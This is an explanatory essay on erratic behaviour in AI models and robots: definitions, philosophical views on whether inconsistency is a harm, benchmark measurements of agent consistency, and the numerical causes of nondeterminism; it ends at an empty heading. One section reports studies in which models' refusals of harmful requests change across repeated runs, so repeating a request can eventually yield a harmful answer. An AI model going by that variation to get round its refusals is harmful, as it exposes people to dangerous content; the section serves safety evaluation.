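# Erratic Behaviour in AI Systems and Robots: Is It a Safety Problem in Itself?

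## What is erratic behaviour, and what would make it a harm in itself?

An AI system or robot behaves erratically when it acts differently on the same input, when a trivial change in input greatly changes what it does, or when it moves jerkily. Anyone who has asked a chatbot the same question twice has probably seen a mild case. Computer scientists, robot engineers, psychologists and philosophers all study this, mostly under other names (inconsistency, brittleness, jerkiness, arbitrariness), and they disagree about why it is bad. Some think it is bad only because of the accidents and mistakes that follow, while others think something has already gone wrong before any accident happens, and perhaps even if none ever does.

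*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case of an airline's customer-service agent. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, that carries out a task by taking several actions with tools, such as looking up a booking and issuing a payment. Given the same customer's refund request five times under the same refund policy, the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice. Measurements of real agents show the same pattern. Nobody is physically hurt, and the airline may never notice. The question is whether anything is wrong with this agent beyond the decisions it got wrong.

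### Three kinds of erratic behaviour

The refund agent shows run-to-run variation, which means that the same system behaves differently when it gets the same input again. The variation may affect only the steps the agent takes, not the final answer. A coding agent adding checks to a login form might start with the web page on one run and the server on the next, and produce working code both times. Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of variation separately because it makes the agent's work harder to review and undo.

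Input sensitivity is a large change in behaviour after a change in input that should not matter. For example, one traveller asks an agent for a flight to New York on "Friday morning", and the agent books it. A colleague asks for the same flight on "Friday AM", and the agent searches the wrong date and books the wrong flight. The change can also come from a system the agent uses, as when an airline's database starts returning its columns in a new order. People must decide which differences are trivial before they can call a response to them erratic. Changing "Friday morning" to "Friday evening" is an equally small edit, but the agent should respond by booking a different flight.

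Jitter means rapid, unneeded changes of action within one continuous course of behaviour. For example, a household robot might carry a cup of tea across a kitchen without spilling any, while its hand twitches left and right the whole way. If the robot twitches in exactly the same way on every trip, it has jitter but no run-to-run variation.

Erratic behaviour is different from randomness, which concerns how a system produces its behaviour. The refund agent could use chance to pick its wording and still approve every time. A system can also behave erratically when chance plays no part in its choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues set their models' "temperature", which controls how much chance enters that choice, to zero where they could. Even at that setting, small differences in how the computers round numbers or share out their load can change the result.

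Erratic behaviour is also different from error. The *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, a survey of inconsistency in large language models, excludes pure inaccuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 being fully consistent. Suppose an agent handles the same refund request five times and approves it three times. If the policy entitles the customer to the refund, three runs succeed, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. If the policy forbids the refund, two runs succeed, *p* is 0.4 and the score is still 0.04. An agent that wrongly refused the refund all five times would score 1.

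There is a practical reason to reward consistency, even consistent failure. Suppose two agents each get 60 per cent of cases right. One always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks, so its operator can identify the rest and send them to a person. The other has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task, so its operator can't tell which tasks to send.

Surprise depends on what the observer knows. An agent that refuses a refund because of a clause the customer never read will surprise the customer, even though it would do the same on every run. Predictability, meaning how well a person or the system's own stated confidence predicts what the system will do, is therefore different from consistency. If the refund agent reports that it is 60 per cent sure of each answer and is right in 60 per cent of runs, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a customer who knows that rate still cannot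 tell what will happen on a particular call.

### Harm, hazard, risk and wrong

To harm someone is, roughly, to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out two definitions as the starting point of safety engineering: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A wet floor is a hazard, and its risk depends on how many people cross it and how badly they are likely to fall. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also defines a risk factor as a property or condition that can make harm more likely or more severe, and gives poor cybersecurity as an example.

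To wrong a person, as distinct from harming them, is to treat them in a way they can justly complain about, whether or not it leaves them worse off. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even though it may do the friend no harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) draw a similar distinction in *What Is AI Safety?*, observing that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. They add that transparency may be worth having in systems that make important decisions about people, even where it prevents no harm.

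Official definitions do not always separate wrongs from harms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists violations of human rights among the harms that make an event an "AI incident", so a wrong that violates someone's human rights is a harm by definition. People using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about the refund agent and still disagree about whether it harmed anyone.

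### What "independent of outcomes" can mean

The claim that erratic behaviour is bad "independent of outcomes" is similarly ambiguous, because "outcome" can mean at least three things.

"In itself" can mean *independent of whether the task succeeded*, which is usually what engineers have in mind. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". In another of their examples, about rule-following, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, but Rabanser and colleagues still count a violation, since a stranger who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut.

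Calling erratic behaviour a "harm in itself" can mean that it is harmful whether or not anyone is physically injured. This is a weak claim that few would dispute. A customer whose refund an AI agent refuses loses money but suffers no physical injury. Perset and Aranda classify financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health, so their definition of harm doesn't require physical injury.

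"In itself" can also mean *independent of any effect on anyone*, which makes the claim far stronger. A simplified version of the refund case tests it. A customer asks once, the agent approves the refund as the policy requires, and the money arrives. The customer never learns that the agent would have refused in two runs out of five, and nobody checks the agent's work, worries about it or plans around it. Anyone who thinks something is still wrong needs an objection that doesn't rest on consequences. It is consistent to see nothing wrong in this case and still believe that inconsistent refunds cost other people money and that a lucky success can hide a fault.

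Many disagreements about erratic machines are about which of these meanings someone had in mind. Suppose an engineer calls the refund agent defective whatever its outcomes, and a manager replies that a fault without consequences is no fault. They could both be right, because the engineer means that a string of correct refunds proves little about the next one, while the manager means that nothing can be bad if it affects nobody.

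It is just as easy to mistake "nobody was injured" for "nobody was affected". Rabanser and colleagues write that an inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous" when a person reviews an AI tool's output before it takes effect. But annoyance still affects someone, whether or not it is serious enough to call a harm. Their complaints about the refund agent (lost trust, a damaged reputation and possible legal liability) also concern effects. Their work gives good reason to measure consistency separately from success, but it does not offer, or try to offer, any reason to think that inconsistency is bad when it affects no one.

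### Four positions

On the **outcome-only view**, erratic behaviour is bad only to the extent that it causes injury, loss or failure. If the customer was entitled to the money, the two refusals were mistakes, and nothing else was wrong. Cases where a steady system does more damage than an erratic one with the same error rate, or where variation does some good, would support this view. Rabanser and colleagues grant, for example, that a brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be a poor one. It can also seem that consistency adds nothing to getting decisions right, because an agent that always decides correctly is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only when accuracy is perfect, and that two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

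The **warning-sign view** treats erratic behaviour as evidence that harmful failures are likely, not as a harm in itself. From a three-to-two split, the airline can infer that something other than its policy is settling refunds, and that the same cause may later produce a worse decision. Perset and Aranda similarly class near misses as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, rather than as incidents. The warning-sign view is right only if systems that vary more go on to cause more harmful failures than steadier systems of the same accuracy, which records would need to show.

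According to the **burden view**, erratic behaviour harms people by making them watch, worry and plan around it, even if nothing goes wrong. The airline pays someone to double-check refunds, and customers learn to keep asking until they get a yes. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and three tool calls on one run, but 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Even if both runs succeed, the finance department cannot set a budget.

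Supporting the burden view requires studies of people. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking the output. This is suggestive, but the category includes both the checking and plain mistakes. A cleaner test would hold the error rate fixed and vary only how consistently the machine behaves.

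The **wrong-in-itself view** goes furthest, holding that erratic behaviour wrongs the people subject to it, whatever its effects. For example, two airline customers make the same refund claim under the same policy and get different answers, and nobody can give either of them a reason for the difference. The view needs a philosophical argument, since no measurement could establish it. Perhaps institutions owe people like treatment in like cases, or a decision about a person ought to rest on reasons that would still hold if someone asked again. The view fits refunds better than robots, since it is hard to say whom a robot arm wrongs by twitching in an empty kitchen. Its defenders must also say who commits the wrong, and the airline that used the software to answer calls is a more likely candidate than the software itself.

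Some of these positions are compatible. Someone can believe, for example, that erratic behaviour predicts accidents and also that it wears people out. The burden view conflicts with the outcome-only view if only money, injuries and failed tasks count as losses, but it becomes a special case of the outcome-only view if an hour of anxious checking counts too.

### Is it a "safety" problem?

Much of the argument about erratic AI is framed in terms of safety, and people disagree about how much that word covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that its meaning has broadened. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later included milder acts, such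 as single incidents (vertical creep), and new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

Fearnley and Habli start from a dominant definition in safety science: a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means bodily injury or severe psychological damage, and what counts as acceptable is a value judgement that varies by industry. They find that "safety" in AI has expanded beyond this definition to cover other kinds of harm (systemic injustice and human extinction) and milder harm (to mood and emotional wellbeing). They take no position on whether this is progress.

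How far the meaning of "safety" must stretch to cover the refund agent depends on why one objects to it. The warning-sign view requires no stretching if the later failures are injuries or damaged equipment. The burden view usually requires vertical creep, because irritation and extra checking are less severe than the harms safety traditionally covers. But safety researchers have long studied mental overload and fatigue, for example in pilots who face overcrowded displays, so the strain of watching an unpredictable machine for hours might already qualify. The wrong-in-itself view requires horizontal creep, because arbitrary treatment is a form of injustice rather than a physical injury.

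Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly. They argue that research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whether catastrophic or modest, and whether or not it uses engineering methods. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in its training text, so a field that studied only the instructions would miss the common cause. They also expect a field to reduce harm more if it ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. Their definition easily accommodates the burden view, but it excludes a wrong that left nobody worse off, which would instead be a question of justice or legitimacy.

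Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, use "safety" only for limits on how severe failures are. They treat consistency as part of reliability, so in their terms the refund agent has a reliability problem.

Scale complicates all these boundaries. Some researchers set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Given such thresholds, Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event, and who gets to decide. Two mistaken refusals by an agent are trivial by any such standard, but the same agent's errors across two million calls are less so. Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

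Calling something a safety problem affects where research money and regulators' attention go. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn that the word stops being a useful guide if everything is a safety issue, but also that a definition limited to the old engineering categories may miss real damage. They see two benefits in a wider definition. It encourages risk managers to consider more of the ways an AI system can do damage, and how those risks interact. It also improves safety cases, which developers in many industries write to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because developers have more reason to specify which harms they mean. The airline's supplier, for example, would have to state whether "safe"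 covers an agent that injures nobody but gives the same customer a different answer on the next call.

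## How much do current language models and agents vary?

Researchers measure how erratic a language model is by repeating or rewording a task and counting how often the result changes. The results depend heavily on the task. The best current model gets nearly the same set of easy questions right on every run, while slightly older agents often complete a long task on one run and fail it on the next. Some of the most alarming figures come from small or old models and may not apply to the strongest systems now available.

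### Scoring an agent over many tasks

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task, and call the average over all the tasks in a test the agent's outcome consistency. The score is derived from the variance of the agent's outcomes. An outcome that can only be success or failure has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds on half its runs. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

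The two agents described earlier are each right 60 per cent of the time, but they differ in outcome consistency. Agent A always solves the same tasks, so *p* is either 1 or 0 on each task and its score is 1. Agent B has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

Two runs of the same task always end the same way for Agent A, but for Agent B they do so 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50 per cent chance that two coin tosses match.

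Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which tends to make an unsteady agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its score averages 0.2. Agent B, whose true score is 0.04, would average about 0.23.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same steps each time. Suppose the airline's refund agent looks up the booking, reads the policy and issues the refund, but on the next run reads the policy before looking up the booking. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, using a standard distance between distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). It gives a perfect score of 1 here because both runs contain the same actions. The other measure compares the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions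 and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that takes two changes in a sequence of three, so the score is one third. Anyone who values varied approaches can leave both measures out of the total.

The measure of input sensitivity is prompt robustness, which is the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60 per cent of the original tasks and 45 per cent of the reworded ones scores 0.75. This measure is cruder than outcome consistency because it detects only a fall in total accuracy. If rewording made an agent fail 20 tasks it used to solve and solve 20 it used to fail, its prompt robustness would still be 1.

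### What repeated runs of agents show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the developer allowed it, and then five rewordings of it.

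Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, a score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, meaning that an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

The gap between the benchmarks may come from how much freedom they give the agent. τ-bench is a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, whereas GAIA lets agents use the open web. Web access also makes the GAIA results harder to interpret, because a search may return different pages on different days. Some of what looks like run-to-run variation may therefore be the agent's response to different input.

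Agents chose much the same types of action from run to run but performed them in a different order. This is often harmless if the task gets done, but a reviewer who has learned to check an agent's work at a certain point can't count on that point coming at the same time in the next run. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA.

More surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its behaviour can vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that steady failure also counts as consistency, so a model too weak to solve anything would score 1. They give this second explanation for a related result, that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones. Anyone choosing a small model for its consistency should therefore also check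 how often it succeeds.

Rewording requests caused agents more trouble than technical faults did. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20 per cent, and most agents handled them well. They also handled changes to date formats and the names of data fields. But several of the same models did markedly worse on GAIA when someone rephrased the request. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models, probably because an airline's booking system allows only a few valid actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a very different search, and each later step builds on the misreading.

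An erratic agent would be easier to manage if it could tell its operator which of its results were doubtful. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than earlier ones, but for most models on τ-bench, the ratings gave no indication of which tasks had failed. Sending those models' least confident cases to a person would have worked about as well as sending cases chosen at random.

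These results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks. Each was run with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold could produce a different pattern. The temperature setting probably makes the models look more consistent than they are in practice, since many products use a higher temperature, which makes output more random.

### Will better models be consistent anyway?

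Rabanser and colleagues take seriously the objection that a perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent. They compare it with a point about fairness: a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group of people than for another. The objection implies that developers should simply make models more capable, and reliability will follow.

They call the argument "practically vacuous" unless agents are perfect, because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers write harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. They add that a model can be accurate on a benchmark's original wording but much less accurate when the wording changes.

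Both sides are partly right. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency must be at least (2*a* − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy, but it is 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Rising accuracy therefore limits run-to-run variation well before it reaches 100 per cent, so the objection is stronger than "vacuous" suggests on any one benchmark that models have nearly mastered. It is weaker where people give agents new and harder work, because accuracy starts low again there.

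Agents are less reliable on long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) have since measured how much unreliability remains when accuracy is nearly perfect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they put 544 easy questions to 18 recent models. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill at the same difficulty, but differ in names, layout or clause order, and sometimes in the right answer.

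Each model answered each question six times. The main score is the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. A single mistake lowers this score sharply. If a model gets a question right on five of its six attempts, only five of the 15 possible sets of four attempts avoid the mistake, so the question scores one third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one question that the model never gets right makes the family's score zero.

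OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top with 92.4 per cent. The table gives results for seven of the 18 models.

| Model | One answer right | Same question right four times out of four | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
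| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The low scores in the last column don't come simply from a lack of ability, since even the weakest models got at least one of the 16 answers right in more than 98 per cent of families. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 per cent doesn't mean that it wavers on the other 7.6 per cent.

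If that model's wrong answers fell at random, an accuracy of 97.8 per cent would give it 16 right answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Two other scores confirm this. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts is 97.9 per cent, and its chance of getting it right all four times is 97.5 per cent. Run-to-run variation accounts for the difference of less than half a percentage point. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, the same two figures are 83.6 and 52.6 per cent.

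Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. (The idea is close to error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs and not from a steady mistake.)

The weaker models vary more here, although Rabanser and colleagues often found small models more consistent. Task difficulty could explain both results. A weak model fails hard tasks every time, which counts as consistency, but it varies most on easy questions, where it succeeds often but not always.

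The best models still show what looks like input sensitivity. For each of the top 12, in 61 to 85 per cent of the question families where the model made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. But Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tend to fail the same question, so the changes between versions may not be trivial. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, compared with 11 across the other three versions combined.

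That version is probably harder for language models in some way that people don't notice, since models from three competing companies all failed on it. Whether the models' behaviour counts as erratic then depends on whether we judge the change trivial by how hard it is for people or for models. Either way, a user who sees four equally easy questions will be baffled by the one failure.

How dependable a model is also varies with its reasoning setting. Many current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and at its lowest effort GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent. Someone who pays for the quick version of a model may therefore get a noticeably less dependable one under the same name. Extra reasoning does little for visual questions, though. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical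 and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept a question only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got it wrong. They also counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points. They don't know how people would do on the same test, because they didn't ask anyone the same question four times. Volunteers who answered one question from each family once, with only pen and paper, were right 90.8 per cent of the time. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get 16 in a row right about one time in five, which would put them near the bottom of the table. Their mistakes might well be concentrated too, in which case they would do better.

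### Refusals that change from one run to the next

Miscounting mugs rarely matters much. Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and it would be more worrying if those refusals depended on chance.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one kind of response.

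That range mixes changes of seed with changes of temperature, so it doesn't purely measure what happens when the same system gets the same request again. With the temperature fixed at zero, 9.5 per cent of requests received more than one kind of response, and at 1.0, 19.6 per cent did. A request also counts as unstable if just one of its 20 responses differs from the rest. On a stricter test, which counts a request as unstable only if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree, the figure was between 7 and 12 per cent.

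Some of the apparent variation may come from the judge rather than the model being tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, verdicts changed on 32 per cent of requests under one judge and 27.3 per cent under another, though both judged the same responses.

The steadiest model, Gemma 3 12B, also refused least, at 78.5 per cent of responses. Qwen 3 8B refused most, at 92.5 per cent, and tied for least steady. Larsen wonders whether there is a trade-off between steadiness and caution. Four models are too few to establish one, but they do show that one cannot tell from a high consistency score whether a model refuses the right things.

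Many safety tests take one response per request. Larsen found that one response matched the majority of the 20 responses about 92 per cent of the time, and that the majority of three matched it 95 per cent of the time.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) repeated each request up to 100 times. In a first trial, with one small model from Google's Gemma family, lowering the temperature reduced safety failures only a little, from 7.6 per cent of responses at 1.0 to 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 5.5 per cent at zero. A second trial compared four models: GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and three small or mid-sized open models. Some that looked about equally safe after three responses per request differed by as much as a factor of two after 20 to 100.

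Three responses could give a misleading picture of a model. If it fails on a certain request one time in 20, three independent attempts have a 14 per cent chance of revealing the failure, and 100 attempts have a 99 per cent chance. A user who repeats the request 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one failure.

Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate the risk seems too strong. A test that samples three responses to each of many requests will miss some occasional failures and catch others by luck, and on average these errors cancel out. The estimate of the overall failure rate is noisy, but there is no reason for it to be too low. However, a short test can't separate the requests that a model handles safely every time from those it handles safely most of the time.

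A failure rate also does not measure variation, because a model could reach 5.5 per cent by always failing on 5.5 per cent of requests and never on the rest. Broadwater reports that the models switched between refusing and complying on some requests even though nothing changed between attempts, but the main figures combine consistent and occasional failures.

Neither study includes a leading model of 2026. Small models vary more on easy questions, so the refusals of the best current models might be steadier than those in the studies. This is a guess, and refusals may not follow the same pattern as answers to easy questions such as counting mugs.

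### Reworded medical questions

The work on input sensitivity in medicine has the same limitation, but it is more serious there. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several specialised medical models, including BioBERT, all of which are far behind current systems. It took multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset and changed either single terms ("shortness of breath" to "dyspnea") or the sentence structure.

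In one example, a question described a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model chose the expected answer, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, when given the original wording. When some terms were replaced, it chose the same diagnosis but stopped following the formatting instructions. When the sentences were restructured, it chose pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that calls for different treatment. In general, models mostly tolerated synonyms and simple paraphrases but often failed when the word order changed or the question contained something misleading, and medical training did not prevent this in the specialised models.

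At least one change in the study was less trivial than it should have been. Alkaeed used software to find replacement terms with similar meanings, and in one example it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). A model that reacts to such a substitution may be responding correctly to a change in meaning. Automatic rewording generally carries this risk, which makes the model being tested look more sensitive to wording than it is.

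Earlier results reviewed by Alkaeed suggest that weaker models were more fragile, as with the easy questions. In one study, GPT-4 lost a little under 3 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers changed the order of the answer options. In another, irrelevant sentences cut the performance of a small Llama 2 model by 20 per cent and that of a Mistral model by 38 per cent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected. These figures can't safely be applied to a system that a hospital might buy today, but they are a good reason for the hospital to ask for that system's equivalent figures.

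### Personality questionnaires

All the measurements so far partly reflect accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes usually becomes more consistent too. A personality questionnaire avoids this problem because its questions have no correct answers for a language model to converge on.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave two questionnaires that psychologists use with people to more than two dozen models, most of them open models from 2024 and 2025. The models rated their agreement with statements such as "Is depressed, blue" on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers put the statements in 250 random orders, kept the temperature at zero, and left earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

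Changing the order of the questions alone shifted the scores. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues take this to suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly modest, though. A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten, and 5 the other time, would have exactly that. People also give somewhat different answers when a questionnaire's order changes, and the study does not measure how much the same person would vary over 250 sittings.

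The researchers suspected that the statements were a poor fit for software, so they wrote new versions. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers to the new versions varied about as much as before. Rewording the statements made the answers of the four largest models in that comparison vary more than reordering the statements did, but for the smaller models it made no clear difference.

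Models that reasoned before answering varied more from run to run than versions that did not. This was true of the open models and of two Claude models from 2025. The comparison used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work badly at zero. In most of the open models where the researchers could check, reasoning also raised the probability that the model assigned to the answer it gave, so this probability could rise even as answers became less consistent between runs.

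On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning generally made models more dependable. This difference probably arises because a question about coffee mugs has a right answer, so different lines of reasoning tend to reach it. When a model reasons about whether it is gloomy, each run can produce a different, equally plausible justification.

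## Why does a small change alter a model's behaviour, and can training stop it?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A single different token early on can therefore change everything that follows. The first difference may come from randomness added on purpose, from rounding in the computer's arithmetic or from the wording of the request. Engineers can already remove the effects of the added randomness and rounding, though this makes the model somewhat slower. Training can reduce sensitivity to wording, but the best results come from very small models, and some methods stop working on unfamiliar tasks.

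### How a model picks the next token

The model first turns each token of the request into a long list of numbers. Its layers, often dozens of them, then recalculate these numbers in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the final list for the last token, which represents the request so far, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

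Suppose the next word the refund agent writes has a 60 per cent chance of being "approve" and a 40 per cent chance of being "refuse". Chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to these probabilities, because always picking the most likely one tends to make text dull and repetitive. An agent that works this way will refuse in about two out of five runs.

The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the odds of approval stay at 1.5 to 1. At 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the agent approves about 69 per cent of the time. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. With these odds, the agent would probably approve every time, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error in the scores can swap their order.

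### Rounding, and other people's requests

Computers constantly make tiny errors because they store only a limited number of digits, and these errors can make a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, gives the example of a computer that keeps three digits. If it adds 23.4 to 1,230, it gets 1,253.4 and stores 1,250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1,273.4, which it stores as 1,270. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,276.8, which it stores as 1,280.

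Real computers keep more digits, but they do an enormous number of additions for each token. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

Thinking Machines found that a common explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. Engineers often say it changes because graphics chips do many calculations at once, and these may finish in a different order each time. But multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

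The main cause is how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each of the chip's processors can work out whole sums. If the batch is small, this would leave some processors idle, so the software splits a sum between several of them and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The number of requests can therefore change the answer, even though no information leaks from one user's request to another's.

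This makes it hard to say whether the system got "the same input". Given exactly the same batch of requests, the server would produce the same answers. But a user who sends one request twice cannot see or control what other people are asking, so to that user, the model's answers vary from run to run.

Thinking Machines removed the effect by rewriting the calculations that involve long sums, so that the additions always happen in the same order whatever the batch size. Before the change, when a large open model was asked 1,000 times at a temperature of zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", it gave 80 different answers. After the change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

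In a separate speed test on a much smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports somewhat smaller slowdowns for SGLang, a program for running language models. Most were between 25 and 45 per cent, and the average was about 34 per cent. Both groups blamed much of the delay on code that they had not yet optimised, so the slowdown may have shrunk since.

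Another approach is to calculate with more digits. Yuan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, proposed storing a model's parameters in 16 bits each, to save memory, but calculating in 32 bits. This makes rounding errors smaller, so they reverse fewer near-ties, but the order of additions can still change the result.

Rounding differences can also disrupt training. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the software that generated a model's practice answers rounded differently from the software that trained the model on them, and the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two calculations matched exactly. A standard statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

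A fixed order of calculation guarantees the same answer only on the same hardware and software, and rewording the prompt can still change the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model repeats the same mistake each time. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, a commentary on the Thinking Machines work, warns that users may be less likely to notice an error that never varies.

### How one token changes the rest

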